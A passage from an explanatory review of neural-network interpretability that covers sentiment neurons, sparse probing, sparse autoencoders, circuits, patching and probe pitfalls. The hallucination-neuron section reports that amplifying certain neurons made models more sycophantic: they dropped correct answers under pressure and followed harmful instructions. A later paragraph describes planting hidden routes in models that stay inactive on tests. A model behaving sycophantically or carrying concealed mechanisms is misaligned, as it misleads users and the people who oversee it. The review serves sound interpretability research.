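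This explanation is inferred from toy models, and experiments on recurrent language models only partly fit it. If a toy feature has its own dimension and that dimension is a unit, the unit is both selective and exclusive, so deleting it erases the feature. But when Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the final value of the sentiment unit, a classifier did nearly as well using the other units. The most likely reason is that real features are correlated. For example, a unit that tracks complaints about late delivery carries information about sentiment even if sentiment also has its own unit. Frequent and useful features also don't always get their own unit. Carvalho found no single unit for spaces between words, although they are among the most common and predictable things in text.

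### A selected sample

Researchers publish the neurons that stand out. If only 1% of the units in a 4,096-unit layer tracked a single concept, researchers would still have about 40 to describe, and readers would learn nothing about the other 99% from those descriptions. Selection can also happen earlier, when researchers decide which concept to look for. Radford's team settled on sentiment before finding the unit, so they did not search thousands of units for anything recognizable. But they also chose a corpus in which sentiment was everywhere. People tend to think of testing for common, useful concepts, which in the toy models are the most likely to have a dedicated neuron.

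Galleries of top examples add to the bias because they can make even mixed neurons and random directions seem to respond to a single concept. The sentiment unit has better support because Radford's team tested it on thousands of labelled reviews, but those tests don't show how typical it is.

Failed searches for single-concept neurons would show how unusual those neurons are, but few such searches are published. Denk's work on song lyrics and Carvalho's on parts of speech are exceptions. In both, sentiment was easier to find than most of the other concepts tested.

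One could test the frequency explanation by retraining the original LSTM on reviews mixed with increasing amounts of other text, such as encyclopedia articles. The number of reviews would have to stay the same, because Denk found no sentiment unit in models trained on too few. If rarity causes sharing, then as reviews make up less of the corpus, the best single unit should predict sentiment increasingly worse than the full vector does, and it should respond more to things other than sentiment. If neither happened even when only one text in a hundred was a review, frequency would not be the explanation.

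To measure the selection effect, researchers would need to list concepts before looking at the units. They could rank the concepts by how often each one occurs and by how much knowing it improves next-byte prediction, then find the best unit for each concept and publish every score. If the toy models are a good guide, clean units will be concentrated near the top of both rankings.

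## Do neurons in current language models carry single concepts?

Some neurons in transformers respond almost only to one broad concept, such as text in French, but most of the neurons that researchers have picked at random and inspected do not. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, chose over 100 concepts in advance to find out which ones have such neurons. The concepts came from ten categories, including programming languages, parts of speech and facts about people. The researchers searched for each concept in the hidden layer of each feed-forward block in seven Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

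### One neuron, two neurons or more

Their method, *sparse probing*, trains a linear probe to predict a concept from at most k neurons. With k = 1, it shows how well the best single neuron predicts the concept, and raising k shows how much additional neurons help. Testing every possible set soon becomes impractical, since 1,000 neurons form about 166 million sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues therefore kept only the neurons whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the concept. For small k, they then used a solver to find the best set among these. For larger k, they trained a probe on many neurons, dropped those with the smallest weights and repeated the process, going from 256 neurons down to one.

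A probe might do poorly with one neuron and well with three because of superposition, but there are other possible reasons. A model could have separate neurons for "alive", "female" and "plays football", each with a single meaning, and identify living female footballers by combining them. It could also have one neuron per sport and none for athletes in general. Researchers can distinguish the second case from superposition by checking that only one sport neuron is active for each athlete, but no such check works for the first.

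The results differed sharply between kinds of concept. For two-word phrases such as "social security", the researchers found many neurons that almost perfectly distinguished the pair from either word with a different partner. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Three neurons in one layer responded to "social security" and to many other things, but few of those activated all three. The sum of their values therefore separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other phrase the researchers observed. Phrases suit this kind of sharing because only one two-word phrase can end at any given word, so the neurons never have to represent two phrases at once.

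Single neurons appeared to isolate concepts that describe a whole passage much more cleanly. The researchers found neurons for French, for patent documents and for code in the programming language Go. Many programming languages use the word "return", but the Go neuron responded to it only in Go code. Fixing such a neuron at zero made the model worse at predicting text of that kind and left its predictions on other text nearly unchanged, so the model uses these neurons and they are fairly selective. In the smallest model, fixing one French neuron at zero raised the loss on French text by 8%. In the largest, it raised the loss by only 0.2%, perhaps because a model with over 500,000 neurons has others that serve the same function.

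Even these neurons may have further meanings. The French neuron also responds to French names in English text, and many of the code neurons stop responding inside comments. A random sample would probably miss a meaning that occurs once in a million words. The choice of comparison text can also hide other meanings. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, where F1 combines the share of titles that the neuron responds to with the share of its responses that are correct. In the raw counts, titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which are too rare among randomly chosen words to have lowered the score much.

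Larger models had better single neurons for programming languages and facts about people, but not for parts of speech or phrases. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that increasing model size has two opposing effects. A larger model can give one neuron to a concept that a smaller model spreads across several, but it can also split a broad concept. For example, it might replace a neuron for capital letters with separate ones for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. A probe for capital letters would then need more neurons, although each would have a more precise meaning.

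### Good probes and good neurons

Earlier work on BERT had also found that small sets of neurons predict grammatical labels well, but these sets contained hundreds of neurons. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) searched all 9,984 neurons in the outputs of BERT's layers. A probe needed 400 of them to label parts of speech about as accurately as a probe using all of them, and 1,500 to label each word's role in the sentence's structure.

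They also set all but a fifth of the units to zero and tested the original probe without retraining it. For parts of speech, accuracy was 90% when they kept the top fifth and 28% when they kept a random fifth. For sentence structure, it was 75% and 71%, so it hardly mattered which units they kept.

In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) identified two mistakes in this line of work, one of which is to confuse a good ranking of neurons with a good probe. Researchers typically train a probe, rank neurons by how much they contribute to it, and then judge the ranking by how accurate the same probe is when it uses only the top few neurons. But a powerful probe can score well even with badly chosen neurons.

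To separate how well a probe classifies from how well it ranks neurons, Antverg and Belinkov swapped rankings between two probes. One probe was linear, and the other assumed that each neuron's values follow a bell curve. They tested 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in a multilingual version of BERT. In some cases, the bell-curve probe did better with randomly ordered neurons, or even with its own ranking reversed, than the linear probe did with its own top neurons, partly because the bell-curve probe tended to memorize which label went with which word. The linear probe did better with a small set of neurons chosen by the bell-curve probe than with a set of its own.

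The other mistake is to treat information that a probe can read as information that the model uses. To test use, Antverg and Belinkov changed selected units and watched which word the model predicted. A successful change would turn "sleeps" into "slept", altering the tense and nothing else. Setting units to zero was uninformative, because in most cases they could silence 200 to 400 of the 768 units in a layer without any effect on the output. They got further by shifting the values from one label towards another:

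h_S ← h_S + α(q(new label) − q(old label))

Here h_S holds the values of the selected units, q is their average for words with a given label, and α sets the size of the shift, which is largest for the top-ranked units. Shifting 50 units chosen for Spanish gender in an early layer changed 49% of predictions, and in 37% of all cases the model produced the right word with a different gender. Setting 50 units to zero changed 1% of predictions and never produced the right word with a different gender.

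The most effective ranking for these changes compared each unit's average value between labels, but it was usually the worst of the three for probing. The units that let a probe read an attribute most accurately are therefore not always the ones that best control it. However, these changes moved the top-ranked unit by eight times the ordinary difference between labels. Like holding the sentiment neuron at +1 or −1, this shows that the units can change the output, but not how much the model relies on them in normal use.

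### One neuron, several data sets

Neurons can also appear to have a single meaning because researchers test them on only one kind of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated each unit of the vector BERT computes for a whole sentence. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences for unit 221 asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. Across four data sets, units showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

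Random directions seemed about as meaningful as single neurons. Two people independently looked for a common pattern in sets of ten sentences. Both found one in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, 82% of the sets that ranked highest along a random direction, and 14% of the sets chosen at random. As in Szegedy's comparison of images, the top examples along any direction are likely to be close together in BERT's space. Each data set also occupies its own region of that space, so a direction's top examples and apparent meaning change with the data set.

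Some units in the study by Bolukbasi and colleagues did track something general. For 1.9% of pairs of a unit and a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the unit's value rose, in all four data sets, whereas the chance of such a trend in even one data set is only 1.7%. The study examined the output of a layer, so their result is weaker evidence about feed-forward neurons, which have an activation function of their own.

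### Neurons against learned features

The best-known evidence against clean feed-forward neurons comes from a comparison with *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs). An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large set:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

The directions d and the constant b stay fixed after training. The strengths f depend on the input and are never negative, and a training penalty keeps most of them at zero. Researchers call each direction, together with its strength, a *feature*.

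In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. They compared the strength of randomly sampled features from an SAE with about one million features to the activation of every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the sampled features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. They also inspected the best-matching neurons by hand and found almost no resemblance in meaning to the features.

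A neuron that correlates weakly with a feature differs from it, but doesn't necessarily mix unrelated concepts. Suppose both are either on or off, the feature is rare, and the neuron is on whenever the feature is but N times as often overall. Their correlation is then about 1/√N. A neuron for bridges that is on 12 times as often as a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge would have a correlation of only 0.29 with it, even though "bridge" is a single concept.

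Direct comparisons of meaning are therefore more informative. Templeton and colleagues inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random features, and found that the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts. They also had another model, Claude 3 Opus, write explanations for 100 neurons and 100 features and use them to predict activations on new text. The predictions were significantly better for the features. Because the neurons were sampled at random, this result avoids the selection bias of published examples. It describes only the typical neuron, though, and a minority could still carry single concepts.

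Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for facts in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models, in *The Knowledge Microscope*. They had a language model predict activations from descriptions and measured how well the predictions correlated with the real values. Features from the residual stream scored about 0.6, four times as high as neurons that an earlier method had linked to the same facts.

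To test selectivity, the researchers chose facts of five types and identified the neurons and features associated with them. They then varied the share of those facts in the input from 0% to 100%. The features were almost inactive at 0% and became steadily more active as the share rose. The neurons were already active at 0% and changed little, so they responded to unrelated facts too.

The third part of their comparison is harder to interpret. Removing the selected features cut the probability of the correct answer by about 85%, nearly twice as much as silencing the neurons. But a feature in the residual stream can include contributions from every earlier layer, while silencing a neuron removes only what that neuron adds. To remove a feature, Chen and colleagues also replaced the activation vector with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, which may have caused some of the drop. Features from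 the feed-forward layers, where the neurons are, make a fairer comparison. Removing those cut the probability by roughly three quarters, still much more than silencing the neurons did.

### A grammar test with 200 neurons

The main evidence in favour of neurons is how few of them a model needs for a particular task. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for *circuits*, small sets of components that together produce a behaviour. They tested subject-verb agreement. For example, the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They measured this preference as m, the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one.

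To evaluate a circuit, they fixed some neurons at their average values and let the others work normally. This gives two measures:

faithfulness = [m(circuit only) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]  
completeness = [m(all but the circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

"Nothing" means every neuron under study is fixed at its average. For example, if m is 5 for the whole model, 0 for nothing, 4.5 for the circuit alone and 0.5 for everything except the circuit, then faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name. The two measures resemble sufficiency and exclusivity, but they test the whole set of neurons, using the model's own behaviour rather than a separate probe.

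Earlier studies concluded that circuits made of neurons are much larger than circuits made of SAE features. Arora and colleagues attributed part of the difference to what those studies counted as neurons. A feed-forward block computes hidden activations, then multiplies them by a matrix to produce the output it adds to the residual stream. The earlier studies treated the units of that output as neurons. Each hidden neuron writes to all 4,096 output units, so a signal on one neuron can become a small change in each of them. Arora and colleagues used the hidden activations instead and got circuits about 100 times smaller for the same quality. They suggest this is because the activation function gives the hidden layer a privileged basis, which the output lacks. The same gap appeared in two Gemma-2 models.

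The circuits were still somewhat larger than those made of SAE features because of the method for choosing neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 feed-forward neurons, too many to ablate one at a time for every sentence, so researchers estimate each neuron's effect by multiplying the change in its value by the gradient of m. This estimate can be wrong where a function curves. Llama's activation function is x · σ(x), where σ is the sigmoid. At x = −1.28 its output is −0.28, but its slope is zero, so the estimate assigns the input no effect on that output. The usual remedy, *integrated gradients*, averages the gradient over several steps, which is slow and can still be noisy in deep models.

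Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP, which computes σ(x) once for each sentence and then treats it as a constant. Multiplying the input by this simplified gradient gives x · σ(x), which is exactly the output. RelP also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals together, because each would otherwise receive credit for the whole product. The simplification affects only which neurons RelP selects, since the researchers tested every circuit in the original model. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the neuron circuits were as small as those built from SAEs.

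They then traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The circuit for this question had 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions were especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". They multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a fixed number. For five of the groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that matched the group's supposed role. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. Scaling the sixth group, for the general idea of a state, did not change the top answer.

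Rescaling a single neuron from the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 such questions. This is good evidence that the model uses the neuron to get from a state to its capital, at least for questions in this form.

### Control without a single meaning

A small set of neurons can control a behaviour even if each neuron responds to several concepts. Suppose p is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and q is 1 in French text and 0 elsewhere. Let one neuron have the value p + 3q and another p − 3q. In English, both equal p, so either would look like a perfect plural neuron. In French, their values depend mostly on the language, but their sum is still 2p. A circuit containing both could score perfectly on an agreement test in either language, although neither neuron is selective for number.

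Some neurons in Arora's agreement circuits are of this kind. The neuron with the largest effect just before the verb responds to the English word "it" at one end of its range and to various Russian nouns and pronouns at the other. Another responds to pairs of names joined by "and" at one end, and to plural verbs and nouns in languages other than English at the other. The automatic description of a third lists the words "car", "short" and "interesting". Others are much cleaner, such as one that responds to plural nouns across several languages. In the Texas circuit, one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston. The researchers excluded 12 neurons that appeared in the circuits for every data set and seemed to be always active.

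Behaviours must share some neurons, because if each needed 200 of its own, the model would run out after about 2,300 behaviours. But a neuron used in many behaviours can still represent a single concept. For example, a neuron that detects plural subjects would be useful for much more than choosing between "has" and "have". The size of a circuit is therefore weak evidence of whether each of its neurons represents a single concept.

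This also explains how Arora's results can be compatible with Templeton's. Most neurons can look confusing across all text while a few hundred are enough for any one task, because most of a neuron's other meanings never come up in a narrow task. Controlling the model on that task may not require neurons that each carry a single concept, but interpreting a neuron's value in unfamiliar text does.

### Neurons for truth and hallucination

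Recent studies have made single-neuron claims about concepts more relevant to safety than grammar is. In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) report neurons that encode truthfulness regardless of the subject. They found the neurons with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Suppressing the neurons lowered scores on TruthfulQA and on other benchmarks. This is evidence that the models use these neurons and that their role extends beyond one data set. It is weaker evidence that the neurons are specific to truthfulness, because scores would also fall if they helped the model answer questions in general.

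In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that predict hallucination, meaning plausible but false answers. They trained an L1 probe on each of six models, using the model's answers to trivia questions. The probes selected fewer than one in 1,000 neurons, and in some models only about one in 100,000. In a test of *sufficiency*, the selected neurons classified 70% to 84% of trivia answers correctly, compared with 56% to 68% for equal numbers of random neurons. Most of the probes also worked on medical questions and on questions about things that do not exist. The exception was the probe for Llama-3.1-8B, which was 43% accurate on questions about non-existent things, compared with 51% for random neurons.

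Gao and colleagues tested how the neurons affect behaviour by multiplying their activations by up to three. The models generally became more willing to accept false premises, believe misleading text, abandon correct answers under pressure and follow harmful instructions. The neurons are therefore not selective for hallucination, and the researchers propose that these neurons encode a broader tendency to comply with the user. That tendency could be a single concept, but the researchers scaled all the neurons together, so different neurons may have driven different behaviours.

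In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in two models with 4 billion parameters and examined the selected neurons more closely. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept only the questions that a model got right every time or wrong every time. On trivia, a probe using nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B had an AUROC of 0.81, meaning that it scored a random false answer above a random correct one 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Eight neurons reached 0.97 on medical questions, but four reached only 0.63 on questions that people had typed into a search engine. Because each question's answers were either all right or all wrong, a probe could succeed by recognizing difficult questions, without detecting anything specific to false answers.

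The effects on behaviour were small. Silencing the nine trivia neurons lowered the share of correct answers from 49.6% to 47.2%, while silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. The drop to 47.2% was statistically significant, but the test did not compare the selected neurons with the random ones. The drop is also surprising, since silencing neurons that promote hallucination should raise accuracy. This may be because Cavus and colleagues silenced every neuron the probe had selected, whereas Gao and colleagues changed only those that predicted hallucination, not those that predicted correct answers.

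The new study's clearest contribution is on *exclusivity*. The probe selected 22 neurons across the three data sets, and 19 of them had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. When several neurons carry much the same information, an L1 penalty tends to keep one of them more or less arbitrarily. Retraining the probe on resampled data therefore gave different selections, which overlapped by 45% to 69% on average (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either). With an L2 penalty, at most a quarter of the original neurons still ranked among the top.

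The selected neurons also varied with the question set. The trivia and medical sets had four neurons in common, while the medical and search-engine sets had none. Yet a probe trained on any one set did better than chance on the other two, so the signal that carries over does not depend on any single neuron. A high correlation still does not prove that another neuron could replace a selected one. Testing that would require removing the selected neurons and training a new probe on the rest, as Donnelly and Roegiest did with the sentiment neuron.

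## What does a direction show that a single neuron does not?

The hallucination probes carried over to new kinds of question even when the neurons they had selected did not. A direction can describe a signal like this because it doesn't matter how the signal is divided among units. If a rotation Q turns every activation vector h into Qh, the same rotation of the weights gives

(Qw) · (Qh) = w · h

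so the rotated direction has the same value on every input as the original one had. The claim that some direction in a layer predicts sentiment with 80% accuracy therefore survives any rotation. The claim that unit 981 does so can fail, because after a rotation unit 981 holds a mixture of the old units. This makes directions the natural thing to study in the residual stream, where the architecture gives single units almost no special role.

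### Finding a direction

The simplest method takes the difference between two averages:

w = average h for favourable texts − average h for unfavourable texts

A logistic probe adjusts its weights until its predicted probabilities fit the labels. A sparse autoencoder learns its directions without labels, but someone then has to find the direction that matches the concept.

These methods can disagree. In the two-unit example, where unit 1 is s + t and unit 2 is s − t, suppose the labelled favourable reviews have an average formality of 2 and the unfavourable ones an average of −2. The averages are (3, −1) and (−3, 1), so the difference is (6, −2). Reading the layer along it gives

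6(s + t) − 2(s − t) = 4s + 8t

which gives formality twice the weight of sentiment. A logistic probe could do better on the same reviews if formality varied widely within each group, because only directions close to the diagonal would then separate the groups perfectly. If every favourable review were formal and every unfavourable one casual, the labels could not tell the probe which concept to follow.

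### One direction for sentiment

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia models. They filled the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it" with either two positive or two negative words and recorded the residual stream at the adjective. They found directions with five methods, including four described here. The difference between the two groups' averages and a logistic probe both used the positive and negative labels. K-means and principal component analysis used no labels. K-means sorts the vectors into two groups and takes the line between their centres, while principal component analysis takes the direction along which the vectors vary most.

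The fifth method, *distributed alignment search* (DAS), uses the model's own output. It relies on *patching*, which replaces part of the activation vector for one input, B, with the corresponding part for another input, A. Along a direction w of length 1, the patched vector is

h_B + (w · h_A − w · h_B) w

DAS searches for the w whose patch changes the model's answer most, for example from praise to criticism.

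In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the cosine between any two of the five directions was between 0.73 and 0.99, while none had a cosine above 0.03 with a random direction. The logistic probe and the difference of averages agreed almost perfectly. DAS and k-means agreed least, with a cosine of 0.73, or an angle of 43 degrees. All five methods used the same template, so any other difference between the positive and negative adjectives could have affected them all. Each direction had weight on many units.

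The direction carried over to different kinds of text. The k-means version, which came from 30 positive and 30 negative English adjectives, also picked out emotional words in web pages and in the opening of *Harry Potter* in French. In 27 sentences with negations, such as "Don't doubt it", the researchers compared the negated word's value along the direction after the first and tenth layers. The value changed sign in 78% to 100% of the sentences, depending on how they had found the direction, so by the later layers the value reflects context as well as the word.

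The patching results were more mixed. In Pythia-1.4B, swapping the value along the DAS direction reversed the model's prediction on every template test sentence and on 53.5% of phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The logistic direction reversed predictions on 86% of the template sentences and 17% of the Treebank phrases, and a random direction on 0% and 0.6%. With two or three dimensions instead of one, DAS reversed predictions on 49% and 39% of the Treebank phrases, perhaps because it overfit the template.

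### Removing the direction, and the role of commas

*Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), the revised version of the work, tests the effect of removing the sentiment signal while the model is running, which nobody has done for the sentiment neuron. Tigges and colleagues asked Pythia-2.8B to judge Treebank reviews as positive or negative, and kept only reviews that contained a comma and were judged correctly by the model. Accuracy therefore started at 100%, and guessing would give 50%. They then fixed parts of the residual stream at their average values in every layer.

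| What they fixed | Where | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | All tokens | Over 99% |
| DAS sentiment direction | All tokens | 62% |
| DAS sentiment direction | Commas only | 82% |
| Whole activation vector | Commas only | 81% |

Holding one direction fixed lowered the model's accuracy by 38 percentage points, from 50 points above guessing to 12. On longer IMDB reviews, accuracy fell from 100% to 57%. The comparison with random directions shows that these drops did not come simply from disturbing the model.

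Fixing the sentiment direction at commas, which have no sentiment of their own, caused nearly half of the total loss. Also fixing everything else at the commas added only about one percentage point to the loss, so for this task the useful information there lay almost entirely along that direction.

A second experiment used short stories in which, for example, Jack loves parties and Carl hates them, and the model had to predict whether one of them felt excited or nervous about a gala. The researchers swapped the information that the preference phrases, the punctuation, or both passed to later tokens. Swapping the phrases alone changed the model's preference by 38%, the punctuation alone by 37%, and both together by 75%. When they inserted 22 irrelevant tokens after each preference, the full stops mattered 15% more than the phrases. The model appears to summarize sentiment at punctuation marks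 and use those summaries later. A search limited to emotional words or the final token would miss these summaries.

### What a probe can learn by itself

A direction needs stronger evidence than a single unit because there are far more directions to choose from. With 100 labelled reviews, a threshold on one unit can produce at most 200 different sets of answers, so 4,096 units can produce at most 819,200. There are about 10³⁰ possible ways to label the reviews, so a unit that matches all 100 labels is very unlikely to do so by luck. A linear probe on all 4,096 units, however, can match any labelling of up to 4,097 reviews, even a random one, unless their activation vectors happen to be affinely dependent.

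Testing a probe on new reviews can show that it has only memorized its training examples, but may not show that it has memorized words, because the same words appear in the new reviews. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. For a probe that labels parts of speech, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels and kept that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this control task only by memorizing each word's label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, which is different from a unit's selectivity for a concept.

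A linear probe on activation vectors from ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Its high control score suggests that it could have learned most of the part-of-speech task word by word. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its control score to 80.6% but its part-of-speech score by only 0.1 points.

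The control score reflects more than the probe's own memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a prompting method that scored 74% on a control task, although other tests suggested the method itself learned little. The proposed explanation is that the representation already identifies each word, which makes even random labels easier to learn. Testing the probe on words it has never seen avoids this problem. Tigges and colleagues did this by holding out 30 of their 85 adjectives for testing.

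A probe can also generalize well while following the wrong concept, as the formality example showed. Researchers can address this by breaking the correlation in the test data or measuring how well a probe could score from the correlation alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activation vectors from a model's written reasoning would lead to a right answer when patched in. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by recognizing position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among vectors at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other.

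### A route the model does not normally use

Patching seems to avoid these problems because it changes the model's own output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how it can mislead, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x:

hidden values = (x, 0, x)  
output = 2h₂ + h₃

Unit 3 carries the signal from input to output. Unit 1 follows the input but has no effect on the output, and unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero. Consider a direction with equal weights on units 1 and 2. Patching its value from an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output from 1 to 5. The patched output matches the output for an input of 5, even though the direction gives no weight to unit 3. The direction correlates with the input through unit 1 and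 affects the output through unit 2, which the network never uses without the patch.

Ablation can mislead in the same way. When the input is 1, setting this direction to zero gives (0.5, −0.5, 1) and an output of 0, which makes it look as if the direction carried the whole signal.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which one person gives something to another. If Mary and John go shopping and John hands over some milk, the sentence should end with "Mary". They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names in the hidden layer of one feed-forward block. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Many changes to this layer cannot affect the block's output, because the block reduces 3,072 hidden values to 768. Without the part of the direction that had no effect by itself, patching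 reduced the preference by 13.5%. Patching the entire layer slightly strengthened the preference.

A DAS direction in the residual stream held up much better after a similar removal. Patching it originally reduced the preference by 140.7%, so the model now usually favoured the wrong name, and the reduction was still 127.5% after the removal. Everything that earlier layers contribute at that token has to pass through the residual stream, so a patch there cannot as easily create a path that bypasses the usual signal. The researchers recommend searching in such bottlenecks and then checking which parts of the model write to the direction and read from it.

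Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They pointed out that the feed-forward patch changed at most 4.2% of the model's answers, which they read as a failure to find anything. They also argued that the check rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, removing the ineffective part of unit 3's direction shortens the direction and lowers the patched output from 5 to 1.8. Restoring its length to 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, brings the output back to 5, but the same correction also lets the misleading direction pass the check. Without the correction, the misleading direction gives 2.6 and looks better than unit 3, so neither version of the check works in this network.

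The disagreement is partly about rotation. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the three hidden units can make the misleading direction take the role of unit 3. Calling it misleading assumes that the original units are meaningful. In GPT-2, the corresponding change of coordinates would have to mix the feed-forward block with the residual stream, which have different functions, so the claim that the direction is an illusion is more convincing there than in the toy network.

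Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that patches based on average differences, SAEs and DAS all produced activation vectors unlike those that occur naturally. These differences can be harmless if they don't affect what later layers compute.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) planted hidden routes in four language models. The routes were inactive on every test sentence but could respond to unusual activation vectors. Distributed alignment search (DAS) was then used to find a direction that controlled the choice between "he" and "she". When the planted routes pushed single units outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on those routes. The distance between a patched vector and natural ones did not distinguish false successes from real ones.

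Liu and Chen check a patch by limiting later units to the values they take in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measuring how much of the effect remains. This check identified false successes with an AUROC of 0.82 or more when single units left their normal range, but was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on out-of-range units. On a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did after the researchers barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The problem may therefore be rare in ordinary use and more common when there is no genuine direction to find.

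The sentiment direction's location in the residual stream and its agreement with simpler methods are reassuring. But DAS reversed three times as many Treebank verdicts as the logistic direction. DAS may have identified more exactly the direction that the model uses, or some of its effect may have come through a route the model does not normally use, a risk that Tigges and colleagues mention.

### Directions that depend on the dictionary

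Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find directions without using labels, but those directions depend on the size of the dictionary and on the penalty that keeps most features inactive. Two well-known effects are *splitting*, in which a larger SAE replaces one feature with several narrower ones, and *absorption*, in which a narrow feature activates instead of a broad one on some inputs where both apply.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied both in *A is for Absorption*, using the first letters of words because the right answer is always known. One SAE for Gemma-2-2B had separate features for words starting with a capital "L" and with a small "l". Such splitting is easy to notice and may be useful. Another SAE had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" but did not activate on "short", although the model could spell the word. A feature for "short" activated instead, and its direction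 included a small component for the initial "S". When the researchers removed that component, the feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling.

The penalty explains why an SAE would learn this. Suppose the directions for "starts with S" and "short" are at right angles and have length 1. Using both features for the word "short" gives each a strength of 1, for a total penalty of 2. A single feature that points along the sum of the directions reconstructs the vector equally well with a strength of only 1.41.

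Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and no SAE feature matched a linear probe at identifying first letters. Shi and colleagues report average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. A feature whose strongest examples all fit one concept may therefore miss many cases of it. Comparing the feature with a supervised probe on labelled examples can reveal those missed cases.

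A larger dictionary also does not simply reveal the model's basic concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE on the directions of a first, and found that many of the first SAE's directions broke down into combinations of features from a smaller SAE. Good reconstruction does not guarantee that an SAE has found all the underlying features either. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), SAEs reconstructed artificial data almost perfectly but never recovered the full set of known features in 200 attempts.

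Training the same SAE several times shows which features are reliable. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run, counting a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 as a match. The stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction of the activation vectors, while the unstable ones more often responded to fragments of words or punctuation. Although the unstable features changed from run to run, together they covered much the same few dimensions each time, along different axes.

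### Concepts that need several dimensions

If a concept occupies several dimensions, there may be no single right direction for it. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this for sentiment in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*. They used GPT-4o to write favourable and unfavourable versions of 221 events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation, in four tones and for four audiences. For each pair, they subtracted one version's activation vector from the other's, in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

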